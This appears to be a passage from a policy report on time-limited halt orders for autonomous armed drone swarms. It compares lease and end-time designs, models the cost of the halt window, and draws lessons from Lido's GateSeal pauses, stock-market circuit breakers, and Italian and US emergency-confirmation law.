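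Even a permission meant for safety can cause harm. In a June 2025 test in California, a drone boat's autonomy software switched on while another boat was towing it. The software required the drone boat to stay 80 meters from other objects, so it sped away while still tied to the towboat. Its erratic movements capsized the towboat and threw the captain, who had no way to take control, into the water. An operator on the dock had released the safety lock with a mistaken message, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A signature check would not have caught the mistake, because it confirms who sent a message but not whether they meant to send it.

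### Two ways to build the expiry

In the first design, the halt message includes an end time. A machine that receives the message stops firing and gets its normal permission back when its clock reaches that time. Any machine the message doesn't reach keeps firing.

In the second design, the machine may fire only while it holds a short-lived permission, which the command post keeps renewing. The command post starts a halt by withholding the renewals and ends it by resuming them.

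Computer scientists call a permission of this kind a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease guarantees that, for a period such as ten seconds, nobody will change the file without the holder's approval. If the holder crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to run out before changing the file. For widely shared files, the server regularly sends every holder an extension. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next extension and waits for the current leases to expire, so it doesn't have to contact the holders about the change. A halt by withheld renewal works the same way, so it stops even a drone that can't receive any signals.

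A drone may keep firing for the full length of its lease after the last renewal, so a shorter lease stops the force sooner. But the command post then has to renew the lease more often, and a brief radio failure is enough to disarm the drone. If leases last five minutes and the command post renews them every minute, a drone can miss four renewals in a row and still fire.

The usable lease is shorter than the nominal one. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a lease of *T* seconds gives its holder only:

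max(0, *T* − *d* − *ε*)

Here *d* is the time the lease takes to arrive, including processing, and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. If *d* + *ε* exceeds *T*, the lease is useless. A ten-second lease was long enough for their file system, keeping total server traffic within about 5% of what a lease that never expired would produce. It would probably be too short on a battlefield. Connecting a commander to a control station took 16 seconds on average over the tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested, so a ten-second lease would run out before a drone with a similar link could reconnect and renew it.

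*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) measured broadcast delays in a flight experiment in which eight vehicles sent one another predictions of where they could go. If the predictions cover too short a period, most can expire before they arrive, and lease renewals could fail the same way.

Different permissions can have leases of different lengths. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a software agent may hold permission to read data for 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20, because changes carry a higher risk weight. An armed drone could have a five-minute lease on firing and a much longer one on flying home.

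The renewals would have to be automatic, because an officer who had to approve 5,000 drones every minute would soon stop checking each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who are asked to reauthorize too often get tired and grant broad approvals.

The main weakness of leases is that anyone who can jam the renewals can halt the force without stealing a credential. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a related "authority-denial" attack, in which an enemy repeatedly causes a system to withdraw its own permissions. If the halt is instead sent as a message with an end time, jamming has the opposite effect, because the drones never receive the halt and keep firing. As with the lapse itself, the choice between the two methods depends on whether idle weapons or unchecked ones would do more harm.

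Leases can also keep a halt from lapsing. If an attack destroys the command post during a halt, nobody sends renewals when the window closes, and the halt stays in force. Backup transmitters would help, but a halt would then have to stop renewals from all of them.

Clock errors matter in both designs, but in different directions. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease becomes unsafe when the holder's clock runs slow, since the holder keeps using the lease after it has expired. A fast server clock is also dangerous. With an end-time message, a drone whose clock is ten minutes ahead resumes firing ten minutes early. An enemy who could push the drone's clock forward by three hours would end the halt immediately.

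If a duration is sent instead of an end time, the clocks don't have to agree, but they do have to run at nearly the same rate. Under the standard rule, which *Bodega* (2025) sets out, the holder stops using a lease slightly before it ends, and the issuer waits until slightly after the end to treat it as over. The margin can be small, because a timer that gains or loses one second in 10,000 is off by only about one second after three hours.

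### Three drones and one halt

Suppose a halt-holder stops the invented force at 12:00 with a three-hour window, and nobody ratifies or cancels the halt. Drone A receives the order at once. Drone B is behind a hill and out of contact until 12:20. Jamming cuts off drone C from 12:00 until well after 15:00. For the lease design, assume that all three leases were last renewed at 12:00 and that renewals resume at 15:00.

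| Drone | Message with a 15:00 end time | Message with three hours from receipt | Five-minute lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, receives the order at once | Paused 12:00 to 15:00 | Paused 12:00 to 15:00 | Stops by 12:05, resumes at 15:00 |
| B, receives it 20 minutes late | Paused 12:20 to 15:00 | Paused 12:20 to 15:20 | Stops by 12:05, resumes at 15:00 |
| C, never receives it | Never pauses | Never pauses | Stops by 12:05, stays stopped until the jamming ends |

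If the halt has a fixed end time, A and B stop at different times but resume together. If it runs for a set period from when each receives the order, they also resume at different times, and for 20 minutes A can fire while B cannot. *LeaseGuard* (2025) identifies the same problem in databases. If two computers start timing a lease at different moments, the lease can end on one before the other, and one may then return outdated data.

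Rebroadcasting makes this worse. If another drone passes on the order at 14:59, a window that runs from receipt would pause the next drone until 17:59. Each relay could instead subtract the time already passed, so that B receives an order to pause for two hours and 40 minutes. B then resumes on time even if its clock disagrees with A's.

The lease works much better for C, the drone the halt-holder has the least control over. A force could use both designs, with a halt message for an immediate stop and a lease to stop any drone that doesn't receive the message. But under the lease, jamming would have disarmed C by 12:05 even if nobody had called a halt.

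The same problem arises at ratification. Suppose higher authority extends the halt at 14:30, but jamming has cut off A since 13:00. Under the end-time design, A does not receive the extension and resumes firing at 15:00. With leases, the command post extends the halt by continuing to withhold renewals, so A needs no new message.

Early cancellation can fail too. If a superior cancels the halt at 12:10 and a relay delivers the original order to B at 12:20, B could stop for a halt that is no longer in force. Each order therefore needs a number, and the relays must pass on the cancellation along with the order.

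### A force that is half paused

A machine that stops becomes an obstacle to those still moving. In a U.S. naval test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, in an incident captured in videos obtained by Reuters. The first boat stalled because of a fault, but a boat that received a stop order just before its neighbor did could be hit in the same way.

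Other vessels still have to avoid drone boats that have stopped. Two months earlier, during a Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews took until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* recounts the episode, which The Wall Street Journal covered in *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

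Swarm software can undermine a halt by reassigning the halted drones' tasks. In the drone-swarm framework with separate return altitudes, drones send regular signals, and if one stops signaling, the software gives its search area to the others. This is useful when a drone crashes. But if halted drones in an armed swarm stop signaling, the software could give their targets to drones that haven't received the halt, and the attack would continue with fewer machines. Halted drones should therefore keep reporting that they have stopped, and the software should freeze their tasks instead of reassigning them.

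A halt order that sends relay drones home can also cut other machines off from later orders. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) notes that losing a relay can split a swarm into separate groups. The groups beyond the relays may then never learn that the halt has been extended or cancelled. This is a strong reason to let relays stay in the air or to bring them home last.

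An enemy may benefit from a partial halt even without causing it. If the drones protecting a convoy pause while its attack drones continue, the convoy is still fighting but has lost its protection. A halt-holder who stops only one area should stop all the machines there that depend on each other, so somebody has to map those dependencies before the fighting starts.

### Tests and requirements from 2025 and 2026

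No known public test has halted a large armed swarm while some of its machines were out of contact. The closest evidence comes from smaller experiments, such as the four-computer test of revoked permissions and the flight with eight vehicles. These give useful figures for message delays but don't show how thousands of weapons would behave.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a 2026 experiment in which British, American and Australian servers shared data from drone swarms. The experiment also looked at how humans stay in control. UK Defence Journal reported that clear rules for how swarms operate emerged as a central requirement, especially when several nations work together. For a halt, these rules would have to specify whether a British officer's order also stops American drones that receive their data through a linked server.

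In the United States, the HALO Act would restrict weapons whose links fail, but it is still a bill. According to Oktenli, Pentagon test procedures already call for testing autonomous systems against electronic attack and exploring how they behave when degraded, but do not yet explicitly call for measuring which actions a weapon has permission to take from moment to moment. Oktenli wants testers to plot these permissions during an attack, to see whether the set of permitted actions shrinks when it should and whether pulsed jamming can make a weapon switch back and forth between engaging and not engaging. A test of a lapsing halt could use the same plot, with the times of the order, the acknowledgement and the lapse marked on it.

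### What the logs must record

Suppose drone B hits a friendly truck at 12:10, ten minutes after the halt-holder's order. A reviewer needs to know whether B ignored the order, received it but failed to act, or had not yet received it. The log should therefore show when and by what route the order reached the drone, whether the signature check succeeded, and when the weapon changed state.

It should also record how far each drone's clock differed from the command post's. If B's clock was 15 minutes fast, its log would show the 12:10 strike at 12:25. A reviewer who compared that with the command post's record of delivery at 12:20 would wrongly conclude that B had fired during the halt.

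For every shot, the log must show what permission the weapon held at that moment and when that permission was due to expire. For a munition already in flight, the log must include the launch time and any attempt to recall it. When a drone stops firing, it should record the cause, because a halt, a missed renewal and a broken sensor can look the same from a distance. When it resumes firing, it should record whether the halt lapsed or a superior canceled it.

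The command post's log should never list a machine as stopped just because the order went out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* applies a similar rule to software, where an operation stays marked "open or unknown" until it is confirmed closed. In the example, C would be listed as unknown for the whole three hours, so the ratifier would know that at least one drone might still be firing.

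Some of this evidence will be lost, because a munition destroys its own log when it explodes and a jammed drone cannot send a copy beforehand. The launching vehicle should therefore record the last permission and target it gave each munition.

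## How long the halt should last

The window has to give the ratifier time to receive the notice, understand it and decide, but every extra hour lets a false halt idle the force for longer. A simple model can weigh the two risks against each other, and the best length depends heavily on whether a superior can end a false halt early. The model's numbers are invented because no known public source gives military values for them.

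### The best window when nobody can cancel

Suppose a halt is justified with probability *q*. A false halt causes harm *c* for every hour the force is idle, and a justified halt that lapses causes harm *H*. The ratifier takes *m* hours to respond on average. In the model, response times follow an exponential distribution, so a ratifier who has been silent for five hours is as likely to answer in the next hour as one who has just received the notice.

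At first, assume that the ratifier can confirm a halt but nobody can cancel one. A false halt then always lasts for the whole window of *W* hours. A justified halt lapses if the ratifier takes longer than *W* hours, which has a probability of e^(−*W*/*m*). The expected cost of a halt is:

(1 − *q*)*cW* + *qH* × e^(−*W*/*m*)

Each extra hour adds the same amount, (1 − *q*)*c*, to the cost of false halts. It also reduces the harm from lapses, but by less each time, because the ratifier has probably answered already. Setting the derivative to zero gives the window at which the two effects balance:

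*W*\* = *m* × ln[*qH* / ((1 − *q*)*cm*)]

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *c* is 10, *H* is 1,000 and *m* is two hours. Letting one justified halt lapse is then as bad as 100 hours of needless idleness. The best window is about 5.1 hours, at which 8% of justified halts lapse.

| Window | Cost of false halts | Harm from lapses | Total | Justified halts that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt allowed | 0 | 200 | 200 | All |
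| 3 hours | 24 | 45 | 69 | 22% |
| 5.1 hours | 40 | 16 | 56 | 8% |
| 8 hours | 64 | 4 | 68 | 2% |
| 12 hours | 96 | 0.5 | 96 | 0.2% |

The exact length is not critical here. Windows of three and eight hours lead to about the same total loss, only about a fifth more than the best window. Errors in *H* and *c* also have a limited effect, because the best window grows with the logarithm of *H*/*c*. Doubling *H* or halving *c* adds 1.4 hours to the window, and overestimating *H* tenfold makes it 4.6 hours too long.

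A slower ratifier needs a longer window, but only up to a point. With the other numbers unchanged, the best window rises to about nine hours when the ratifier takes nine hours on average to answer. It then shrinks, reaching zero when the average is 25 hours, because the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of an answer. This assumes the harm from a lapse happens all at once. If the machines did harm at a steady rate until the ratifier answered, a slower ratifier would also mean more harm after each lapse, and the best window would keep growing.

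### Adding early cancellation

Now suppose the ratifier can also cancel a halt, and takes just as long to cancel a false one as to confirm a justified one. A false halt ends when the ratifier answers or when the window closes, whichever comes first, so it lasts *m*(1 − e^(−*W*/*m*)) hours on average. The expected cost becomes:

(1 − *q*)*cm* + [*qH* − (1 − *q*)*cm*] × e^(−*W*/*m*)

In the example, the part in square brackets is 200 − 16 = 184. Because this is positive, the cost keeps falling as the window gets longer, from 200 with no halt to 16 with an unlimited one, so a persistent halt is better than any that lapses.

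An extra hour before the halt lapses matters only if the higher authority still hasn't answered when that hour begins, because an answer either confirms the halt or ends it. The drawbacks and benefits of each extra hour therefore shrink at the same rate, so if the first hour is worth having, the hundredth is too. This is a serious objection to lapsing halts, at least where superiors always answer eventually and are willing to cancel.

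Superiors who fear blame for restarting the machines may let a false halt run out rather than end it themselves. If they do this half the time, the best window in the example is 6.4 hours, even if they always answer in the end. The lapse restarts the force without anyone having to take responsibility for the decision, which is useful when the halt was false but dangerous when it was justified.

Sometimes no superior will answer at all. Let *u* be the chance that nobody can reach any senior person, however long they try. A false halt then lasts for the full window, as it did without cancellation, and the best window is finite again:

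*W*\* = *m* × ln[((1 − *u*) / *u*) × (*qH* / ((1 − *q*)*cm*) − 1)]

With *u* at 0.05, the best window is about 10.8 hours. About 5.4% of justified halts still lapse, nearly all of them because nobody was there to answer. Setting the window too long is safer than setting it too short. The expected loss is about 30 at 10.8 hours, 35 at 24 hours and 42 at five hours.

The best window gets shorter as superiors become harder to reach, from about 14 hours if *u* is 0.01 to 7.7 hours if *u* is 0.2. This is because, in the model, a longer window only postpones the harm when nobody will ever confirm the halt. In practice, someone could fix the fault during the delay. If a technician can replace a faulty target list in six hours without a general's help, a window longer than six hours prevents the harm even when every general is out of contact.

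### Peace, crisis and combat

*H* and *c* affect the window only through their ratio. In peacetime, an idle force loses little. In a crisis, idleness does more harm, but one wrong strike could start a war. In combat, every idle hour may lead to deaths. The next table uses invented values for each case and keeps *q* at 0.2 and *m* at two hours.

| Situation | *c* | *H* | Best window without cancellation | Best window with cancellation and *u* = 0.05 |
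|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime patrol | 1 | 1,000 | 9.7 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Crisis | 20 | 10,000 | 8.3 hours | 14.1 hours |
| Example above | 10 | 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Combat | 100 | 1,000 | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Air defense under attack | 200 | 1,000 | None | None |

In the last row, the best window is zero, so halt-holders should have no power over those machines. Near this limit, bad guesses affect the result much more. Doubling *c* from 100 to 200 removes the halt entirely, whereas doubling it from 10 to 20 shortens the window by only about an hour and a half.

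A faster ratifier can make a halt worthwhile again. Suppose a commander on watch during combat answers in 15 minutes on average, but jamming raises *u* to 0.2. The best window for air defenses is then about 42 minutes instead of zero. A military that wants to allow halts in combat might therefore gain more from keeping a ratifier on permanent watch than from adjusting the window.

Smaller halts can last longer if *c* falls by a larger factor than *H*. Stopping ten of the 5,000 drones might cut *c* from 10 to 0.02, but a strike by one of those ten on a friendly ship could still do a tenth of the original harm. With cancellation and *u* at 0.05, the best window for that halt is about 19 hours.

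The model is poorly suited to sabotage because it counts every idle hour as equally harmful, and a saboteur would pick the most harmful one. Fast cancellation and limits on how much one person can halt are better defenses against this than a shorter time limit.

A single standard length would be too long in combat or too short in peacetime. Since a halt message can carry its own end time, the command post could adjust the standard length to the alert level without changing the drones' software. The people who can order a halt should probably not choose its length, because someone who is sure a halt is needed will tend to pick the longest one allowed.

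### Lido's rule for an 11-day pause

Lido, a financial service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a working rule for the same problem. Its customers deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and earn rewards while Lido uses the deposits to help run the network. Smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain, handle deposits and withdrawals. Owners of Lido's LDO token govern the service by voting, an arrangement called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO).

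If a flaw in a smart contract lets thieves withdraw other people's money, a vote to stop them takes days. GateSeal lets a small committee pause certain contracts at once. According to Lido's *GateSeal*, a paused contract stores the time at which it will resume, and resumes at that time without an order from anyone. This is very close to a lapsing halt, in which the committee orders the halt and the voters decide whether to confirm it. Like many time limits in emergency law, the pause lasts for days because a large body has to vote.

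*GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* sets the pause at twice the governance reaction time plus one day. Since a vote takes five days, the pause lasts 11 days. Lido says this leaves time to prepare a proposal, and to vote again if the first vote fails to reach its quorum, the minimum support it needs.

A vote could fail because too few people take part. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* puts the quorum at 50 million tokens and notes that votes often clear it by only a few million, even when almost nobody is opposed. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* records that the 2025 vote to renew GateSeal, the emergency brake, got about 50.1 million tokens in favor and 36 against. That was only about 108,000 tokens above the quorum.

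If the ratifier decides by fixed-length votes, the pause must last at least as long as a vote. A four-day pause would always lapse before a five-day vote ended. Suppose each vote fails for lack of turnout with probability 0.2, another invented figure. If the pause allows time for only one vote, 20% of justified pauses lapse. If it allows time for a second vote when the first fails, 4% lapse, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, since voters who ignored the first vote may also ignore the second.

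If the invented force set its window at twice its mean response time plus one hour, the window would be five hours, which is almost the same as the best window without cancellation, but only by coincidence. Lido doubles a voting period of known length, whereas the ratifier's two hours are an average, and 8% of answers would take longer than five hours. A closer military version of Lido's rule would add together a deadline for the ratifier, a second one for a deputy, and time to prepare the case.

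### From GateSeal to CircuitBreaker

*Lido V2 GateSeal Committee* describes the original 2023 arrangement. The committee had six members, three from Lido and three from outside, and any three of them could trigger a pause of two contracts that handled withdrawals. The pause lasted six days, twice the three-day voting period at the time. The committee could use this power only once, and if unused, the power expired on May 1, 2024.

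Lido did not want to depend on a small committee, so it deliberately made GateSeal expire. It was an "inconvenience bomb" that token owners had to replace at least once a year. Each replacement needed a new contract, an outside check of it, an informal poll and a binding vote.

*Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argued for the first renewal, in 2024, on the grounds that a needless pause would do little harm, since it would stop only withdrawals, and only for a limited time. In the model's terms, *c* was small. In the informal poll, 56.1 million tokens were cast in favor and 90 against. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the binding vote finished on April 26, five days before the old power expired, so a short delay would have left Lido with no fast way to pause.

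*Renew GateSeal* describes a drill that the committee held on a test network on June 5, 2024. After organizers told the members of a supposed flaw, the members took slightly under 25 minutes to contact one another, decide what to do and send the signed order. A real response could be faster, according to the report, because the test software had technical problems. But Lido had announced that a drill would take place by the end of June, so the members may have been more alert than usual. Even 25 minutes would be far too slow to stop a drone that is already attacking.

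In March 2025, Lido lengthened its votes from three days to five, partly because participation was falling. Active voting power had dropped from 88.4 million tokens in late 2023 to 63.5 million in late 2024. Lido extended the pause from six days to 11 to allow for the longer votes, so any future false pause would last five days longer unless voters ended it early. A military's false halts could also last longer if it moved confirmation from one general to a committee.

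Lido also added more seals. One, for a program open to smaller operators, needed four of six signatures. By April 2026 there were four seals covering more than ten contracts, and Lido had to renew all of them. Pausing even some of a seal's contracts also uses up the seal. In an example from Four Pillars, a committee that pauses two of a seal's eight contracts can no longer pause the other six, even if the attack spreads to them.

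*CircuitBreaker*, a proposal from April 2026, set out a permanent replacement for the GateSeal and reported that nobody had triggered a GateSeal in three years. With no uses to examine, it is impossible to tell whether six or 11 days would have been enough. It is also hard to estimate more than roughly how often such a committee acts, since three years without a use would not be surprising even if the average were one use every two years.

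According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the new contract still allows a committee only one pause, but now applies that limit to each contract separately. A committee that pauses one contract loses its power over that contract until voters restore it, but can still pause its others. The committee cannot choose how long a pause lasts. Voters can change the standard length, but only within fixed limits of five and 60 days. A military could similarly let commanders adjust the length of a halt within limits set by law, so that a commander who disliked halts could not cut it to one minute.

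CircuitBreaker pauses last 21 days at first. This allows ten days for two votes, seven for analysis and preparation, and four for a mandatory delay before a decision takes effect. The delay comes from a 2025 reform called Dual Governance, which lets Lido's customers resist decisions they dislike. The old rule left only one day for everything except voting.

Lido's rules allow delays longer than the 21 days it describes as covering the worst case. Under *LIP-28*, customers who lock up 1% of the tokens that represent deposits can stretch the delay to between five and 45 days. If they lock up 10%, decisions stop until the protesting customers have withdrawn their money. A justified pause could lapse during such a dispute, before the flaw is fixed.

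Lido's solution is a Reseal Committee, which can make an existing pause indefinite while a dispute is blocking the normal process. When Lido set it up in 2025, it had the same six members as the GateSeal committee of the time but needed five signatures instead of three. Because the Reseal Committee covers the rare long delay, Lido can keep the ordinary pause fairly short. The drawback is that the same people call the pause and extend it.

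In May 2026, token owners approved the switch from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker in an informal poll by 54.3 million tokens to none, according to Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker*. Each committee's power used to expire every year. A committee now keeps its power by sending a test message, called a "heartbeat", at least once a year. If it misses the deadline, it loses its power and needs a vote to regain it.

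Four Pillars warns that a heartbeat may become a routine task the committee does in private, whereas the yearly expiry forced all the token owners to discuss whether the brake still made sense. A heartbeat also shows only that the committee can still sign a message, not that its members would recognize an emergency.

Lido's heartbeats test the people who call a pause. A military could test its ratifiers similarly, by sending practice notices at random hours and recording how long they took to answer. A year of weekly tests would give 52 response times, enough for a rough estimate of *m*. The tests would also give some idea of *u*, although peacetime tests would understate how often ratifiers are unreachable in war. The military would still have to use judgment to set *H* and *c*.

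### Where the comparison with Lido fails

The most important difference is that no enemy can seize a paused contract by force. While Lido's withdrawals are paused, the money stays where it is, and customers mainly lose the use of it. If air defenses are paused for the same reason, an enemy can destroy what they protect. Lido can use a window of 11 or 21 days because *c* stays low throughout the pause. In war, the enemy chooses when to attack, and *c* may jump from almost nothing to a very high value within a minute.

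A pause also works more reliably at Lido than in a military force. The blockchain holds one shared record of whether a contract is paused, and CircuitBreaker checks that the pause took effect. A drone that is out of radio contact behind a hill can keep firing after a halt begins, so part of the halt may pass before the drone stops.

Lido made its window long enough for a decision, but repairs can take longer. In April 2026, thieves exploited another company's bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains. The losses at that company, Kelp, threatened EarnETH, a separate Lido investment product. *Kelp Incident Review* covers the pause that followed, which lasted about four weeks. A 21-day window would have expired before the pause ended, unless somebody had extended it.

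Lido doesn't use automatic expiry everywhere, either. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee that can shut Lido's bridges with three of five signatures. On March 3, 2026, Lido paused deposits on one of these bridges as a precaution after learning of a weakness, according to *[Security Bulletin] Batched Immunefi-reported Weakness Disclosure* (2026). Lido planned to reopen deposits by a vote after fixing the code, so this pause worked like a persistent halt. We can therefore learn little from Lido's known 2026 pauses about how well a timed pause works.

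### Trading pauses measured in minutes

Stock exchanges have often paused trading for much shorter periods. Most of these pauses start automatically when prices move too far and end without anyone's confirmation. They are useful evidence of how much people can do in a few minutes, but not of whether a higher authority will respond when asked to confirm a halt.

One of the shortest halts took place on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the two main US market regulators, describes how the exchange's computers stopped trading in a leading stock-index future for five seconds as its price plunged. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling to absurd prices. A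 very short halt may be enough to interrupt machines that are reacting to one another, provided it covers all of them.

American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the pauses worked as intended and calmed the market. This is encouraging, but the group included the exchanges that ran the pauses, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without them. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that triggered the pause.

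China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5% fall in stock prices and a full-day closure after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on the first day. On January 7, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the first pause ending, and trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began. Regulators suspended the system that evening. The two limits were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the market shut.

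*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), shows in a theoretical model that as prices approach the limit, the expected pause makes them more volatile and makes the pause itself more likely. The American working group found no significant "magnet effect" of this kind in March 2020. A commander who expects a halt might similarly order strikes early, before anyone has checked them, but no known evidence shows whether commanders would do this.

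Short pauses can also end before anyone has solved the problem. American exchanges pause trading in a single share for five minutes when its price moves too far too fast. Regulators counted 1,278 of these pauses on August 24, 2015, in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each.

Fifteen minutes is enough for traders to read the news and change their orders. It might also be enough for a duty officer to check whether a target list is out of date. But if the ratifier takes two hours on average, 88% of justified halts would lapse unconfirmed after 15 minutes. A window that short makes sense only if the people on watch can settle the question themselves, or if the ratifier is already on the line.

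## Who confirms the halt and by what rule

How long a halt should last before it lapses depends on how fast the higher authority answers, and so on who that authority is. The commander one level up might answer in minutes, while a committee might need hours to assemble. But that commander may have given the order that led to the halt, so speed can't be the only criterion for choosing who confirms it.

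### What the ratifier should decide

A ratifier could ask whether the halt was justified when the halt-holder called it, or whether it should continue given what people know now. The answers can differ. Suppose an officer halts the drones because their target list is out of date, and a technician replaces the list 40 minutes later. The halt was justified, but there is no longer any reason to continue it. Suppose instead that the officer misread a date and the list was current, but the technician who checks it discovers that the drones are mistaking ambulances for army trucks. The halt should continue even though the officer's reason for it was wrong.

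The ratifier should decide only whether the halt continues. A reviewer can judge the officer's conduct later, using the logs. If the ratifier had to judge it before the halt expired, they would take longer to answer, and some might let a necessary halt lapse to avoid endorsing a sloppy decision.

It can be right to continue a halt that is probably false. As before, *c* is the hourly harm of a false halt and *H* the harm when a justified one lapses, but *q* is now the chance, on present evidence, that the danger is real. Continuing for *t* more hours is better than restarting if:

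*q* > *ct* / (*ct* + *H*)

With *c* at 10 and *H* at 1,000, a three-hour extension is worthwhile if there is at least a 3% chance that the danger is real. In combat, with *c* at 100, the threshold rises to 23%. A general who puts the chance at 10% should therefore extend the halt in the first case and end it in the second. If the general asked only whether the officer was probably right, he or she would end it in both. The formula assumes that three more hours are enough to find out whether the danger is real.

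### Four possible ratifiers

The ratings in this table come from reasoning, since no known public test has compared ratifiers for a halt.

| Ratifier | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Exposure to attack or capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next commander | Minutes, if on watch | High | Low | High, since one attack may cut off both commander and halt-holder |
| Senior officer outside the operation | Minutes to an hour | Moderate | Moderate | Lower, if based elsewhere |
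| Civilian leader | Minutes to many hours | Low without a briefing | High, except over the leader's own orders | High, as an obvious target |
| Collective body with a quorum | Hours, unless always on call | Mixed | High, if its members owe their posts to different people | Hard to eliminate but easy to keep from meeting |

The next commander up is the best choice to confirm a halt called for a technical fault. This officer knows the plan and which units the halt has left exposed, and can question the halt-holder directly. But the two probably read the same displays, so both may believe the same false alarm.

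An officer outside the operation needs a briefing before deciding whether to confirm the halt, but has less reason to defend the plan. A national command center could have such an officer on duty around the clock. The Pentagon's National Military Command Center already monitors for attack and sends out nuclear orders, and if an enemy destroys it, its work can pass to a command post aboard an aircraft. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that one of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes.

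A civilian leader has the authority to decide how much danger the country should accept, but may be hard to reach and would be busiest in the crises where a halt matters most. The American president is probably the best-connected civilian leader in the world, since a military aide with communications equipment is always close by. Even so, after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Reagan and the aide became separated, and the FBI later found Reagan's nuclear authorization card in a hospital trash can. In an early-warning crisis, Knight-Boyle reports, officials usually confirm the facts first and bring in increasingly senior people, with the president last.

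Unlike the other three, the collective body can still act when some of its members are dead or out of contact. But it adds little independence if its members also call the halts, a weakness of Lido's committee for extending a pause.

Any single ratifier needs a deputy, and Minuteman missiles offer a model for when the deputy should take over. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the missiles start monitoring for a command from an airborne command post. They do not launch on their own, and any other crew can answer the prompt. A halt notice could go to a deputy if the ratifier doesn't answer within ten minutes, long before the confirmation window closes. If the ratifier and deputy are each unreachable 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both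 are unreachable only 0.25% of the time. The reasons are much more likely to be related if they work in the same building.

### Quorums and absent members

As an invented example, suppose a committee has nine members who answer and vote independently. Each has a 0.7 chance of answering within the window. Those who answer vote to confirm a justified halt with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3.

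| Rule for confirming | Justified halts confirmed | False halts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One ratifier, equally reachable and equally reliable | 56% | 21% |
| Five yes votes out of nine, so that absence counts as a no | 64% | 2% |
| More than half of those who answer, with a quorum of five | 85% | 9% |

The committee does better than the single ratifier under either rule, but how it counts absent members matters a great deal. If absence counts as a no, more than a third of justified halts lapse, many of them because too few supporters answered in time.

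The committee's advantage over a single ratifier also depends on good communications. If jamming cuts each person's chance of answering to 50%, the committee reaches its quorum only half the time, no more often than a single ratifier would answer. At 30%, the committee reaches its quorum only about 10% of the time. Lowering the quorum to three would raise the committee's rate in the 50% case to 91%, but two votes could then be enough to confirm a halt, and an enemy would need to deceive or threaten fewer people.

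### Confirmation rules in Italy

Several countries have laws under which an official's urgent act lapses unless someone else confirms it. Article 13 of the *Constitution of the Italian Republic*, in the Senato della Repubblica's official English text, normally requires a judicial order before anyone can detain or search a person. In urgent cases defined by law, the police may act first, but they must refer the measure to the judiciary within 48 hours. The measure is void if the judiciary does not validate it in the following 48 hours, so an unconfirmed detention can last at most four days.

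Article 21 has the same structure with shorter limits. The police may seize a periodical when the matter is absolutely urgent and a judge cannot act in time, but they must refer the seizure to the judiciary within 24 hours, and the judiciary then has another 24 hours to validate it.

Separate limits for reporting and deciding keep a slow report from using up the judge's time. Although a halt order reaches the ratifier automatically, the halt-holder's reasons can arrive later, and a ratifier cannot do much without them. A military could therefore give the halt-holder 15 minutes to send the reasons and start the ratifier's time when they arrive. If they never arrived, the halt would end early.

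Italian criminal procedure also requires the judge to decide whether the arrest was lawful and then, separately, whether the person should stay in custody. A ratifier might similarly ask whether a halt was justified and whether it should continue, but may have only minutes to decide, rather than the days a judge has.

### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) usually requires a court order for electronic surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the attorney general authorize surveillance before getting an order, after reasonably determining that there is an emergency and that the facts would support an order. The attorney general must inform a judge when authorizing the surveillance and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop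 once it has obtained the information sought, once a judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

The emergency gives the attorney general extra time, but the judge still applies the same test as in an ordinary case, including probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This supports having the ratifier ask whether the halt is justified at the time of review, not just whether the halt-holder's decision was understandable.

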